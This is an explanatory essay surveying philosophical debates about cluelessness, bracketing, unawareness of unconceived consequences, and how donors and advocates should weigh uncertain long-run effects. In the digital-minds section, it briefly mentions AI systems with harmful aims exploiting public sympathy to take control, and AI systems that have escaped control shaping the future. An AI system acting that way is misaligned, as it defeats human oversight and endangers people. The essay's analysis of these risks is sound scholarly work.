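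A reader of *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* makes a similar point with animals. The essay counts the benefit to a child as a strong reason to give £1,000 to an anti-malaria charity, but notes that a child who survives may eat animals for decades. The reader suggests putting the animals that the saved children will eat in one group, and everyone else, including the children, in another. On the reader's argument, we should expect those animals to suffer and have no idea about the net effect on everyone else, so we should set everyone else aside and not give.

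Suppose that saving the child is worth 10, that the animals' suffering is worth −12, and that the effect on everyone else lies between −60 and 60. The donor could then group the effects in either of these ways:

| She keeps | She sets aside | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The child: 10 | The animals and everyone else: −72 to 48 | Give |
| The animals: −12 | The child and everyone else: −50 to 70 | Do not give |

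The essay argues that the choice of effects is not arbitrary, because a reason must rest on causal claims that we have evidence for. This requirement may exclude DiGiovanni's chain of events leading to extinction, if the evidence for it is thin enough, but it does not exclude the suffering of animals, since a child who grows up will very probably eat some. The essay allows that this suffering may be a very strong reason against the donation, and that the donor may remain clueless about what to do all things considered. Another reader asks how the donor is then supposed to decide.

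A better answer is to treat each individual as one unit, and to settle this before looking at the effects. The donor then may not make the child's interests unclear by grouping the child with strangers. In the example, she would count the child and each of the animals, and leave out everyone whose prospects were unclear. The total is 10 − 12 = −2, so she should not give.

Some people will dislike that verdict, but it now depends on the figure of −12 rather than on how she draws the groups. She can investigate that figure, and might find that the gift would cause fewer additional animals to exist than she thought, or that their lives would not be bad on balance.

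### The case for starting with persons

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), a defence of the bottom-up theory written under the pseudonym Impartial Partially, insists that the units must be persons, though Kollin and colleagues do not. It argues that people give us contrastive reasons, which are reasons to choose one option rather than another. The better off someone would be under the first option than under the second, the stronger the reason.

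In the three-person case, person 1 would be better off under a, and so could object if the agent chose b. Given what the agent knows, neither person 2 nor person 3 could object to either option on grounds of their own welfare. The only complaint is against b, so the agent should choose a. Impartial Partially accepts that this violates statewise dominance, and holds that altruists should care more about what they can justify to each individual than about which total is higher.

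The essay also argues that the top-down theory is arbitrary because it uses groups that cannot be enlarged, when it could have used the groups with the most members. If the groups it uses disagree, a group of one can block a group that contains almost everyone.

Contrastive reasons give the bottom-up theory a better reply to Hedden than the one in the original paper. We add up the contrastive reasons, and anyone for whom neither option is better has none to add. Hedden could still object that such a person has conflicting reasons of uncertain strength rather than none. The essay's answer is that these conflicts belong within one person's life, and should count against other people's interests only once they have settled into a preference for one option. That is a substantial moral claim, and someone who cares about total welfare has little reason to accept it.

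To support the claim, Impartial Partially borrows a case from Shelly Kagan. One world contains infinitely many people, one at each whole-number level of welfare, positive, negative and zero. In a second world, the same people are each 100 units better off. Both worlds have exactly one person at every level, so comparing only the lists of welfare levels misses that everyone has gained. The case shows that it can matter who has which level of welfare. But everyone is clearly better off in the second world, so ordinary Strong Pareto gives the right answer. The essay concedes that such cases do not by themselves establish the bottom-up theory.

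A variation on the three-person case counts against the bottom-up theory. Suppose the three people have not yet drawn lots to decide who will be person 1, person 2 and person 3. Each of them can expect (1 + 10p + 10(1 − p))/3 = 11/3 from a and 20/3 from b, whatever the value of p, so the theory recommends b, which is better for all three. Once they have drawn lots, the theory recommends a, although nobody has learned anything about the event and the totals are the same. A defender can say that person 1 now has a complaint that nobody had before, but all three would have wanted the agent to promise in advance to choose b.

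### Whole lives or parts of lives

A reader of the essay raises a problem about what counts as a person's interests. Suppose an act will give you a tasty snack but leave broken glass in the ground, where it will probably injure somebody in a hundred years. The act will also affect the long-run future in ways you cannot assess. Those effects could make the injured person's life better or worse overall, so it may be indeterminate whether the act is in their interests. You would then set that person aside and favor the act because of the snack. This seems wrong, because the injury is clearly the more important of the effects you can assess.

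Impartial Partially doubts that the injured person's prospects would be unclear, because a society in which people still cut themselves on buried glass cannot have changed very much. If they are unclear, the essay accepts that the snack counts and the injury does not, but adds that we have other moral reasons not to leave glass where it will hurt people. Another commenter, Jim Buhler, points out that you probably don't know whether the snack will improve your own life as a whole either. The theory can give guidance only if the agent can judge the effect on at least one person's whole life.

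The nets pass this test more easily than the snack, because the first child would otherwise die before age five. It is less obvious that the wish makes the second child's whole life better. If that is unclear, the donor should set the second child aside as well, and the nets win by 10 instead of 9.

Kollin and colleagues allow for smaller units, which they call "person-episodes". The donor could then count the injury as a harm to one part of a life without knowing how the rest of that life would go. However, smaller units also give her a larger number of distant episodes to consider. Some will be clearly better under one gift and some under the other, and she can't set those aside.

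### People who exist only if one option is chosen

The donation table groups future people into a single party, which we can't do if each person is a separate unit. The donor will also change who is born, like the pedestrian who stops to help the old lady. Almost every person in the distant future will exist only if she chooses one particular gift. To compare the gifts for such a person, she has to compare that person's life with never existing, a comparison some economists consider meaningless.

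Clifton, who judged the competition in which the essay was an entry, found its case for the bottom-up theory compelling but thought it should say more about this problem. One possibility is to count never existing as zero. Suppose that Ana can be born only if the donor pays for the nets, and Ben only if she pays for the wish. Either would have a life worth 50, and given the right gift, the probability that each is born could be anything from 0.1 to 0.8. The nets are then better for Ana by 5 to 40, and the wish is better for Ben by 5 to 40. The donor cannot drop either of them, so the advantage of the nets is

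9 + (5 to 40) − (5 to 40) = −26 to 44.

The bottom-up theory therefore permits either gift. The top-down theory does too, because Ana and the two children together favour the nets, while Ben and the child hoping for a wish together favour the wish. The real future contains vast numbers of people like Ana and Ben.

The donor could avoid this result by using regions of space and time as her units, as Kollin and colleagues suggest. A region that contains Ana if the donor pays for the nets might contain Ben if the donor pays for the wish. The advantage of the nets in that region lies between −35 and 35, so the donor drops the region, and the nets win by 9. Clifton thinks definite answers are much more likely for regions than for persons, but admits that regions do not seem morally relevant, so a donor who uses them to favor the nets is relying on a division she has no moral reason to care about.

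Michael St Jules, another commenter, proposes matching people across possible futures instead. We already regard someone as the same person in two futures because the same earlier causes, such as their genes, shaped their mind in both. St Jules suggests treating sameness as a matter of degree, so that Ana and Ben could be counterparts if they had enough causes in common, and the donor could then treat them as one unit. Impartial Partially rejects such counterparts as foreign to a person-centred view, and it is hard to see why Ben's happiness should make up for Ana's never existing.

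Impartial Partially also declines to count never existing as zero welfare. Mogensen writes that people who do not exist have no level of welfare, "any more than logic has a well-defined temperature". If so, the comparison for Ana would be indeterminate and the donor could drop her. But Impartial Partially argues that this goes too far, because if an act would create somebody called Alice, whose life would be full of suffering, her suffering is plainly a reason not to do it.

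On the essay's view, Alice's reason therefore has a definite direction but an indefinite strength. Suppose her life would be worth −10, and the probability that the act creates her could be anything from 0 to 1. Our reason against the act is then worth between 0 and 10. If the act would also save Mel from malaria, a benefit worth 5, the total lies between −5 and 5 and either choice is permissible. If Alice might instead have had a happy life, and her prospects were unclear overall, we should set her aside and save Mel. This fits the theory, but it means that a single probability function on which Alice's prospects are slightly good can be enough to exclude her possible suffering entirely.

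St Jules expects that without counterparts the bottom-up theory will rarely tell anyone what to do, because so many possible people favour each option. Impartial Partially replies that if many people have strong claims on both sides and we can't tell which are stronger, altruists should not favour either option. DiGiovanni agrees that a lack of guidance would not show that the theory is false, but thinks it undermines the essay's claim to preserve guidance. The author concedes that the claim should have been more precise.

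This also affects one of Kollin and colleagues' main conclusions, that bracketing favours charities with clear benefits in the near future over those that aim to improve the distant future, because we can seldom tell what is better for distant people. If persons are the units, the donor may know which gift is better for Ana and which is better for Ben. But she doesn't know how to weigh their interests against each other, and neither theory lets her set them aside for that reason.

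### Does a bracketed verdict carry full weight?

Suppose the donor solves these problems and finds that, under bracketing, the nets are better by 9. DiGiovanni doubted that such a verdict has the "moral urgency" of an ordinary expected advantage of 9. The donor still cares about the people she has set aside. Some effects on them favor the nets and others count against the nets, and she does not know how to weigh these effects against each other.

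*Impartial Partially* argues that this objection would prove too much. Imagine that the nets save a child's life and have an exactly even chance of greatly helping or greatly harming an enormous number of people. The donor cares about those people too, and she knows that the nets may be disastrous, but nobody thinks this makes saving the child less urgent. In both cases, the paper argues, the long-run effects give her no contrastive reason for either gift, so the child's interests have their full force.

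In his reply, DiGiovanni agreed that if persons are the units, those whose prospects are unclear give the donor no contrastive reasons, and only the reason to save the life remains. But he had been thinking of moments within people's lives as the units. At that level there are long-run reasons on both sides, and the donor does not know how to weigh them. He also denied that she must give a bracketed verdict as much weight in her final decision as an expected advantage of the same size, even if the bracketed verdict is the only one that impartial concern for consequences supports.

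The difference matters when the donor has other kinds of reason to consider. Suppose she has promised the money to her brother. With even chances, the nets have an expected advantage of 9 for everyone affected, which she can weigh against her promise. With bracketing, she can say only that the nets have an advantage of 9 for the people she has counted. If Impartial Partially is right that the others give her no reason at all, that figure is complete, but if Hedden is right that they give her reasons of uncertain strength, it overstates what she knows about the good the nets will do.

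DiGiovanni finds some bracketed verdicts weighty. In one example, he imagines that he can help someone he loves avoid a pointless pain in the near future, but can't tell how this will affect the rest of their life. If he divides that life into short periods and sets aside the later ones, bracketing favors helping.

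## Advocacy for digital minds: consequences nobody has thought of

Under bracketing, the donor sets aside the people for whom she can't say which gift is better. To do that, she needs at least a rough idea of how each gift might affect them. But some consequences of her choice have never occurred to her, so she can't sort them by the people they affect.

DiGiovanni's example is a campaign for the welfare of digital minds, computer systems that might have experiences and so might suffer. An advocate can name good reasons to campaign. People may create huge numbers of these systems and treat them badly, and AI systems that are treated fairly may be more willing to cooperate with humans. Then she comes across a suggestion she had never considered, that the campaign might make it easier for AI systems with harmful aims to take control by exploiting the public's sympathy. She can weigh this risk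 along with her other reasons, but what should she now believe about the consequences she still hasn't thought of?

### Why nobody can give the catch-all a probability

Philosophers of science met this problem when they tried to say how evidence supports a theory. Let H₁ to Hₙ be the theories that scientists have proposed, and let C be the hypothesis that the truth is something nobody has proposed. Abner Shimony (1970), in *Scientific Inference*, named C the catch-all. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of H₁ given some evidence E is

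P(H₁ | E) = P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) / [P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) + … + P(E | Hₙ) × P(Hₙ) + P(E | C) × P(C)].

The last term requires two numbers, how probable the catch-all was beforehand and how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true. We can work out what a particular theory predicts, but the catch-all covers every theory that nobody has stated, so it makes no specific prediction. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, Wesley Salmon (1990) thought that finding the second number was hopeless because it would require predicting the future of science. The principle of indifference doesn't help either, since we can't count the theories the catch-all covers.

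Salmon's solution was to compare theories in pairs. The denominator is the same for H₁ and H₂, so it cancels when we take the ratio of their probabilities. Scientists can then conclude that one theory is ten times as probable as another without saying anything about C. The advocate can't do the same, because she is comparing actions, and any consequences she hasn't thought of contribute to the expected value of each one.

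The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *"Reverse Bayesianism"*, suggest that people who learn of a new possibility should keep the ratios between their old probabilities the same. If the advocate thought one future twice as likely as another, she should still think so after she learns of a third. But this rule doesn't determine how much probability the third future should get, which is what she needs to know.

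### Coarse descriptions of familiar possibilities

The futures she has thought of raise a similar difficulty. "People treat digital minds well" might describe a world with a few contented machines or a galaxy full of them. DiGiovanni calls this coarse awareness, where the agent's description of a possibility covers futures that differ enormously in value.

Suppose that campaigning moves 10 per cent of probability from a middling future to a good one, and 1 per cent from the middling future to a terrible one. Let g be how much better the good future is than the middling one, and l how much worse the terrible one is. Then

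change in expected value = 0.1g − 0.01l.

If g could be anything from 1 to 100 and l anything from 1 to 1,000, the change lies between −9.9 (0.1 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000) and 9.99 (0.1 × 100 − 0.01 × 1). The advocate knows all the probabilities, so the whole range comes from not knowing how good or bad the futures are. Campaigning is better only if l is less than ten times g.

She could take the midpoint of each range, 50.5 for the gain and 500.5 for the loss, which gives a change of +0.045. If the terrible future could be worse by up to 1,100, the same method gives −0.455. She could instead take the middle in orders of magnitude, which is 10 for the gain and about 32 for the loss. That gives +0.68, and the longer range barely changes it. So the verdict depends on which kind of middle she uses and on exactly where she ends the range for a catastrophe she can hardly describe.

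DiGiovanni's 2025 essay works through a similar example about AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they have harmful aims. In one set of estimates, the research has these effects:

| Who shapes the future | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that have escaped control | −0.020 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 |
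| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 |

Multiplying across and adding gives +0.0058, so the research seems worthwhile. If a future shaped by benevolent humans is worth only 0.2, the total falls to −0.0122. DiGiovanni thinks either figure is defensible, since "benevolent humans" covers both people who go on to reflect carefully about ethics and people who never do.

The advocate can divide the possibilities more finely, but each category will still contain futures she hasn't imagined. She could ask how easily people will be able to tell whether a machine is sentient, how much sympathy the public already has, and whether AI systems will be cooperative by default. Even if each question has only two answers, ten questions give 1,024 categories and twenty give more than a million, so she can consider only a few questions.

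### The argument in three premises

In June 2026, DiGiovanni restated the case for suspending judgment as an argument with three premises. The argument applies only to preferences based on an impartial comparison of the options' consequences.

According to the normative premise, we are justified in preferring A to B only if we in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A seems good by some rule of thumb.

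The conceptual premise is that when our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no argument for expecting the idealised value of A to be higher than, lower than or equal to that of B. This rules out both precise expected values in such cases and the looser idea that we should always make a best guess.

The empirical premise is that unawareness makes our understanding of every pair of actions at least that coarse. It follows that we are never justified in preferring one action to another on these grounds.

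This doesn't affect other grounds for action. DiGiovanni mentions honesty and compassion, which can still guide someone who has no idea about total consequences. He also thinks it matters which premise a critic rejects. Someone who rejects the normative premise and brackets the unclear effects should arguably favour causes with benefits in the near future. A critic who accepts that premise but believes in best guesses should weigh as many strange, far-reaching considerations as possible before guessing. Both critics reject the argument, but they may give money to different causes.

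The empirical premise is by far the most ambitious because it covers every pair of actions. Richard Ngo objects that we are unaware of many things even in simple decisions, such as whether to eat a sandwich, yet we are surely not clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree. Our understanding is too coarse when arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details change how the actions compare. We know how sandwiches affect people and have eaten many of them, so no reasonable way of filling in the details makes eating one look dangerous. This is a fair answer about the eater's own health, but it makes the argument depend on how much the missing details could matter in each case, which a general definition of unawareness can't settle.

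### Why the unknown considerations may not cancel

The advocate might say that the unknown considerations cancel in expectation because she has no idea whether they favour campaigning. The remote effects of helping someone across the road cancelled in the same way. DiGiovanni answers that this symmetry is implausible because learning of one new consequence should change her beliefs about the others.

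Suppose the known considerations favour campaigning by 5, and ten more remain undiscovered, each worth 3 or −3. The advocate then discovers one of the ten, the danger of public sympathy, which is worth −3, so the known considerations now favour campaigning by only 2. What she should expect from the other nine depends on what she had assumed about the ten.

| Her assumption about the ten | Expected total of the other nine | New advantage of campaigning |
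|---|---|---|
| Exactly five are good and five are bad | 3 | 5 |
| Each is good or bad independently, like a coin toss | 0 | 2 |
| Every number of bad ones, from none to ten, is equally likely | −9 | −7 |

Under all three assumptions, the expected total of the unknown considerations was zero before she discovered anything. Under the first, finding a bad one means fewer bad ones remain, so the verdict doesn't change. Under the last, finding a bad one suggests that most of the others are bad too, so she should stop campaigning.

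The result also depends on how she found this consideration rather than another. If each bad consideration was twice as likely as each good one to catch her attention, the last row gives about −4.6 instead of −7. So to calculate the effect of a discovery, she needs to know how likely she was to make it under each hypothesis about what remained to be discovered. She can't get these likelihoods from what she knows about advocacy or AI.

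A commenter on DiGiovanni's summary took this as good news, arguing that if we discover that our estimates are biased in some direction, we should correct them and carry on. DiGiovanni replied that the information suggests several different corrections and that it is ambiguous which one we should make, which is different from saying that no correction is needed.

The reply seems right about the example, but the example uses a small known advantage. If the known considerations had favoured campaigning by 50 before the discovery, the three assumptions would give 50, 47 and 38, and she could campaign without choosing between them. So the argument shows that we can't assume symmetry after each discovery, but it leaves the choice open only if the undiscovered considerations could be large compared with the known ones.

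### Why the known considerations may be a poor sample

The advocate could extrapolate instead of assuming symmetry. If most of the considerations she has found favour campaigning, perhaps most of those she hasn't found do too. Pollsters reason this way when they question a thousand voters, but they choose the voters at random, and the considerations she has found may not be a random sample.

DiGiovanni argues that the considerations that occur to us depend on what interests us, whom we talk to and what we happen to read, so they aren't a random sample. In a small community, the founders' concerns spread to everyone else, and members repeat each other's conclusions. He compares this to searching under a streetlight with no reason to think the lit area is typical.

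Suppose an advocate has found eight considerations for campaigning and four against, all of equal weight. If she was twice as likely to notice one in favour, the undiscovered ones are probably about evenly divided. If she was three times as likely, most of them probably count against campaigning. Enthusiasm for the cause might make her more likely to notice considerations in its favour. But critics enjoy finding ways good intentions backfire, so if she is well-read, she may have come across a disproportionate number of considerations against.

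She could assume these biases cancel out, but DiGiovanni thinks that is no better founded than the original assumption of symmetry. This point would be easy to overstate, though.

If she had found thirty considerations in favour and one against, she would have to be thirty times as likely to notice favourable considerations as unfavourable ones for the undiscovered ones to be evenly divided. A lopsided list is therefore some evidence about the undiscovered considerations, unless something has distorted it very badly.

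### Experiments on what people leave out

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people allow for missing possibilities by showing them a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch, and on average they put 7.8 in the seventh.

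Other participants saw a diagram without three of the named branches. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so by the first group's estimates, participants should have assigned that branch 46.8 failures in one version and 61.1 in another, but they assigned it 14.0 and 22.7. Experienced mechanics also allowed too little for the missing causes. Asking people to consider the diagram's completeness only partly corrected the error.

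Hirt and Castellan (1988) offered a more charitable explanation in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*. Someone who sees no branch for the ignition may reasonably count an ignition fault as a battery problem, and so may not have forgotten it. But Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, found the same pattern among hospitality managers and attributed it mainly to their not thinking of the missing causes.

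*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) reports a related effect. People asked for the probability that a death had natural causes gave an average of 58 per cent. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their average estimates added up to 73 per cent. A possibility seems more likely when someone spells out its parts. Nobody can spell out the parts of "something I have not thought of", so the advocate will probably give it too little weight.

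People also overlook things that matter to them in their own decisions. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked participants to write down all their objectives for a decision such as choosing an internship. The participants then marked every objective relevant to them on a longer master list and rated how important each one was. Across three studies, they had left out nearly half of the objectives they later marked, and they rated the omitted ones almost as important as those they had thought of. The researchers found the same thing in a case study at a technology firm.

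Marking an item on a list is easier than thinking of it, so some participants may have marked objectives they cared little about. The importance ratings make this unlikely to explain the whole result. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), a later paper by the same researchers, found that people listed more objectives if they saw the names of general categories, or if someone warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to find more. So people can overcome some of this unawareness. However, both experiments concern missing objectives that another person could have supplied, so they can't measure how much nobody has thought of.

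### Number, weight and direction

These experiments give the advocate good reason to think her list is incomplete, but much less reason to think it is wrong. In the fault-tree experiment, every missing cause was another way for the car to fail, so forgetting causes could distort the estimate in only one direction. A missing objective, by contrast, could favour either of the two internships.

Suppose she has listed six reasons for campaigning and two against, each worth 1, for a net total of 4 in favour. Like the participants in the second experiment, she has overlooked about half of the considerations, so another eight are missing. If each of these is also worth 1 and is equally likely to favour either side, the chance that they reverse her verdict is 3.5 per cent, with an 11 per cent chance of a tie. If each is worth 10, the chance of a reversal rises to 36 per cent. The number of missing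 considerations therefore matters less than their weight, and Bond and colleagues found that the omitted objectives were slightly less important than the listed ones. To defend the empirical premise, DiGiovanni needs evidence of omissions that were much more important than the listed considerations.

### Did past reversals come from unforeseen considerations?

He finds this evidence in the history of large-scale attempts to do good. Altruists have repeatedly come across considerations that reversed their view of a project, which suggests that more remain undiscovered. He calls this a pessimistic induction, after the argument that today's scientific theories are probably false because most past theories were.

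In July 2026, a critic asked in *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip you're aware of?* for clear cases where people were confident that something was good, learned of a new consideration, and became confident that it was bad. A defender of the argument thought this was too much to ask. If someone is very unsure but leans towards a project, and then leans against it after one discovery, their original verdict already depended on how they had allowed for what they didn't know.

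The defender's best example was campaigning against beef. People who give up beef may eat more chicken and fish. It takes well over a hundred chickens to provide as much meat as one cow, so a successful campaign could increase the number of animals on factory farms. Many people who cared about animals presumably thought such campaigns were clearly good until they heard this.

The critic replied that the problem was not new. Brian Tomasik had written about it in 2007, and the critic had discussed it at one of their first effective altruism conferences. DiGiovanni also gives the example that warning people about dangerous AI may encourage some of them to build it. Nick Bostrom had called this kind of risk an "attention hazard" in 2011, and the critic remembered someone using it in 2015 to argue that an AI safety organisation did more harm than good. The critic thought people had known about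 both risks but misjudged their size.

The two kinds of mistake call for different responses. Someone who tends to misjudge known risks can study past errors and widen the margins on new estimates, but this doesn't help with a risk they never thought of, because they have no estimate to widen. The critic added that effective altruists used to expect big new considerations, but that their discussions now sound like more precise versions of those from 2016, with more evidence but not many new hypotheses.

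The reply was that people's earlier awareness had been coarse. They knew their work might backfire but gave the risk too little weight because they hadn't pictured the specific ways it could happen. The experiment on causes of death makes this psychologically plausible. But almost any misjudgment would count as coarse awareness on this account, since a person who underestimates a risk can nearly always picture it in more detail. To count as separate evidence, an example should involve a mechanism that people could not have named if asked beforehand.

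Older history may offer more convincing examples of unconceived considerations. Another participant suggested gunpowder, which alchemists discovered while looking for an elixir of eternal life. They could hardly have imagined modern warfare. Another example, from Greaves and William MacAskill, is of altruists in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without considering the benefits of science. The critic doubted the importance of these examples, partly because studies of how long the effects of historical events last generally find weaker effects than one might imagine.

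We can't use these examples to estimate how often promising projects turn out badly, because people chose them because they had reversed. Suppose someone examined twenty projects that once looked good and found that six now look bad. That would be a reason to be less confident in the next promising project, but fourteen of the twenty would still look good. The record would count against the next project only if more than half had reversed, or if the reversals did much more harm than the successes did good. People also notice mostly reversals from good to bad, since they mostly carry out projects that look good, and a project they wrongly rejected leaves no failure to notice.

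DiGiovanni uses the historical record only to show that the missing considerations can be weighty, so the record doesn't need to point towards harm. He relies on the symmetry and sampling arguments to show that the direction of these considerations is unclear. The historical cases support the claim about weight fairly well for people hoping to influence events centuries away, but they give less support to extending it to every pair of actions.

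### The fallibilist reply

Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, accepts that it is often extremely hard to tell what would be best. But being unable to answer a question so far is different from believing that nobody could reasonably answer it, however carefully they investigated. Chappell regards that belief as a strong sceptical claim and compares it to doubting that the external world exists. We can't prove to a determined sceptic that the world exists, but we may still reasonably believe that it does.

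Chappell is therefore more confident that the conclusion is false than that all three premises are true. Someone who gave each premise a probability of 0.8, and treated them as independent, would give all three a probability of only 0.51. It seems obvious that we should expect starting a nuclear war to be worse for the world than not starting one, so we should suspect any argument that implies otherwise.

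A commenter responded by inventing "Anti-Richard", who judges that a nuclear war would be good on the whole because survivors might build a more peaceful civilisation, or aliens with better values might settle the space that humans would have taken. The commenter's challenge is to explain why we should trust either Chappell or Anti-Richard over the other, when both have considered the same things and reached different judgments.

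Chappell answers that no neutral procedure could settle this, just as none could settle whether to expect the future to resemble the past. We have to judge which claims are more credible in themselves. The commenter thought the cases were different. People who misjudged what happens when you jump off a cliff tended not to leave descendants, so we have some reason to trust our judgment about cliffs. No such process has corrected our judgments about all the consequences of a nuclear war until the end of time.

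I think the commenter has the better of this exchange.

People are as convinced that nuclear war is wrong as they are of anything. But the millions of foreseeable deaths are enough to explain that conviction, so its strength is weak evidence that anyone can judge the total consequences, including the unforeseen ones.

Chappell also proposes Value Correlation, the principle that acts with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good long-run effects. Saving lives and giving people more control over their own should usually help later generations too, though there will be many exceptions. If the principle is true, the advocate has a reason to expect the unknown consequences to favour the option that looks better.

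Even a tiny correlation between visible and long-run effects would make a large difference. Suppose an act's visible benefit is 10, one standard deviation above the average for acts of its kind, and long-run effects have a standard deviation of 1,000. With a correlation of 0.01 and a simple linear relationship, the expected long-run effect is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which doubles the act's expected benefit. With a correlation of −0.02, it is −20, which outweighs the visible benefit. Nobody can measure a correlation that small across centuries, so the principle has to rest on common sense. The commenter pointed out that visible effects can also conflict with each other, since saving human lives may mean more animals on factory farms.

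Chappell separately objects to the conceptual premise on the grounds that the evidence may support one precise probability best, even if we know no procedure for choosing it. This is possible, and it would refute the claim that every precise figure is arbitrary, but it would not help the advocate find the best-supported figure.

### Acting as if nothing were missing

A more practical reaction is to ignore the problem. If the argument is right, no action is better than any other, so the advocate loses nothing by acting as if it were wrong. DiGiovanni replies that she has other values, so if impartial concern doesn't favour the campaign, she might do better to spend the time on her family or on keeping her commitments. He adds that "ignore it" is ambiguous, since it could mean counting only near-term effects or making a best guess about all of them.

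One entry in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) tries to make the instruction clear by starting from the assumption that most acts make only a modest difference to the total good. Strong evidence can overcome this assumption, but speculative arguments hardly affect it. A standard statistical formula shows how this could work. If the assumed effects have an average of zero and a standard deviation of s, and an estimate m has an error with standard deviation e, then

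expected effect = m × s² / (s² + e²).

Let s be 10. A well-supported estimate of 10, with an error of 3, gives an expected effect of about 9.2. A speculative estimate of −1,000, with an error of 10,000, gives about −0.001. The advocate can rely on the effects she has good evidence for and ignore most of the others. She can still consider some small chances of large effects. The chance that one vote decides an election is tiny, for example, but there is good evidence about both the chance and the result.

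The weakness is the choice of s. Helping someone across a road changes who is born, and the effects of this are far larger than the visible benefit. If s is 10,000 instead of 10, the speculative estimate gives an expected effect of −500. The entry's defense of the smaller figure is practical, on the grounds that no evidence could show where our reasoning should begin. That may be true, but someone who chooses a starting point because it leads to clear decisions can't cite those decisions as evidence that the missing consequences are small.

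### Choosing by tossing a coin

Elliott Thornley's entry accepts imprecise expected values but argues that they still justify some preferences. For example, suppose the probability that public sympathy would help harmful AI systems take control could be anything from 0 to 1. The advocate has three options.

| | Sympathy helps them take control | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign for digital minds | −10 | 10 |
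| Campaign against the idea | 10 | −10 |
| Waste the money on a muddled campaign | −1 | −1 |

She can't rank either of the first two options above the muddled campaign, because each is worse than it on some probabilities. But she could toss a coin to choose between the first two. Her expected result would then be 0 in both columns, which is 1 better than the muddled campaign whatever the probability. She is therefore justified in preferring the coin toss, so the conclusion that no such preference is ever justified must be false.

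In Will Aldred's report on the competition results, a judge liked this argument but doubted that we can identify the options it rules out, or that people with imprecise beliefs must prefer tossing a coin. The example works because the two campaigns have exactly opposite effects, which the advocate has no reason to expect. The argument also leaves her free to campaign on either side. An option can remain permissible because it is best on one probability function, even if it is terrible on others, and the judge thought such weak support should rarely outweigh other moral views.

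### Reversals in a game of chess

*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) challenges the empirical premise most directly. West argues that people often have all the relevant facts but haven't put them together, so discovering a consideration is like finishing a calculation. For example, someone may know that people who give up beef eat more chicken, and that chickens are small, without concluding that a campaign against beef could increase the number of farmed animals.

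Chess players are in the same situation. They can see the whole board, and with unlimited time they could work out the consequences of every move. A beginner may see that a bishop can take a pawn but miss the reply that makes this a blunder. Chess programs need a rule for when to stop searching for such replies. In Stockfish, the leading program, the rule depends partly on how often the top-ranked move has changed. In West's example, the top-ranked move changes from a knight move to a bishop move at the sixteenth stage of the search and back at the eighteenth. The search continues until the twentieth stage, when the top-ranked move has been the same for three stages in a row.

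West applies the same idea to moral decisions. Let v be the advocate's current estimate of the advantage of campaigning, and let R be the expected square of the total change in this estimate if she went on thinking for ever. West assumes that she can't predict whether further thought will raise or lower her estimate, since if she could, she should change it now. It follows from a standard result called Cantelli's inequality that

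probability of a reversal ≤ 1 / [1 + (|v| / √R)²].

If v and √R are both 10, the probability of a reversal is at most one half. If v stays at 10, the probability is at most one fifth when √R is 5, and at most about 4 per cent when √R is 2. She can estimate R from her past changes of mind. If they have been getting steadily smaller, she can expect little further change. An unexpectedly large change should raise her estimate of R and keep her thinking.

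This depends on people finding the weightiest considerations first. West argues that they usually do, at least by their own standards. Someone choosing between two research projects will think early about how useful the results would be, and only much later about which project their friend Bob finds more exciting. Bob's opinion might prove crucial if he later becomes a powerful politician, but West would count that as missing information about the world rather than a failure to think.

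One commenter, Pedro Afonso, objected that the rules in chess programs work because developers have tuned them on huge numbers of games, and that the programs can fail badly in unfamiliar positions. West replied that the inequality holds in any setting, but agreed that the estimate of R depends on experience with similar problems. West also accepts that the limit may not be small, and that a person whose estimates have settled may still be badly wrong about the world.

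The model improves on a general worry about unknown considerations because it allows for different answers in different cases. A choice that has survived years of scrutiny without a reversal is better supported than one that changed last week. But a lack of recent reversals could also mean that people have stopped looking, as the critic who asked for clear examples admitted. The model also assumes that the advocate has a single number for v, which DiGiovanni denies. And if her future changes of mind average zero, the expected advantage is v however large R is, so much of the model's conclusion follows from the assumption that she can't predict their direction.

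Research could at least make R less of a guess. DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where crucial considerations have turned up at different rates, to see which methods keep working as such discoveries become more frequent. Advocacy for digital minds has very little history on which to test these methods.

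## Tomorrow's sunrise: whether unconceived considerations defeat a known reason

Suppose the advocate for digital minds accepts that there are important considerations she has never thought of. An essay from August 2026 argues that she may still rely on the reasons she started with, just as we rely on physics to predict that the sun will rise tomorrow.

The essay's example is a donor who judges a well-tested anti-malaria charity better than an untested one. She has good evidence that the first charity reduces child deaths, and she asks whether anything of similar weight favours the other. If she finds nothing, her reason stands, even though she hasn't added up every consequence of each gift. According to the essay, we predict the sunrise in the same way, from gravitation and the physics of stars, without first ruling out that some process nobody has conceived of could prevent it.

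The essay argues that DiGiovanni's objection to expected values doesn't apply to judgments made by comparing reasons directly. Calculating a total requires putting a figure on the consequences nobody has thought of, and any figure would be arbitrary. Comparing reasons doesn't require that figure, though a reason may still be weak or be defeated by a stronger one. The essay admits that this won't settle every choice. Two approaches to AI safety may have no clear winner, because the known reasons balance or because nobody has found any that are specific enough.

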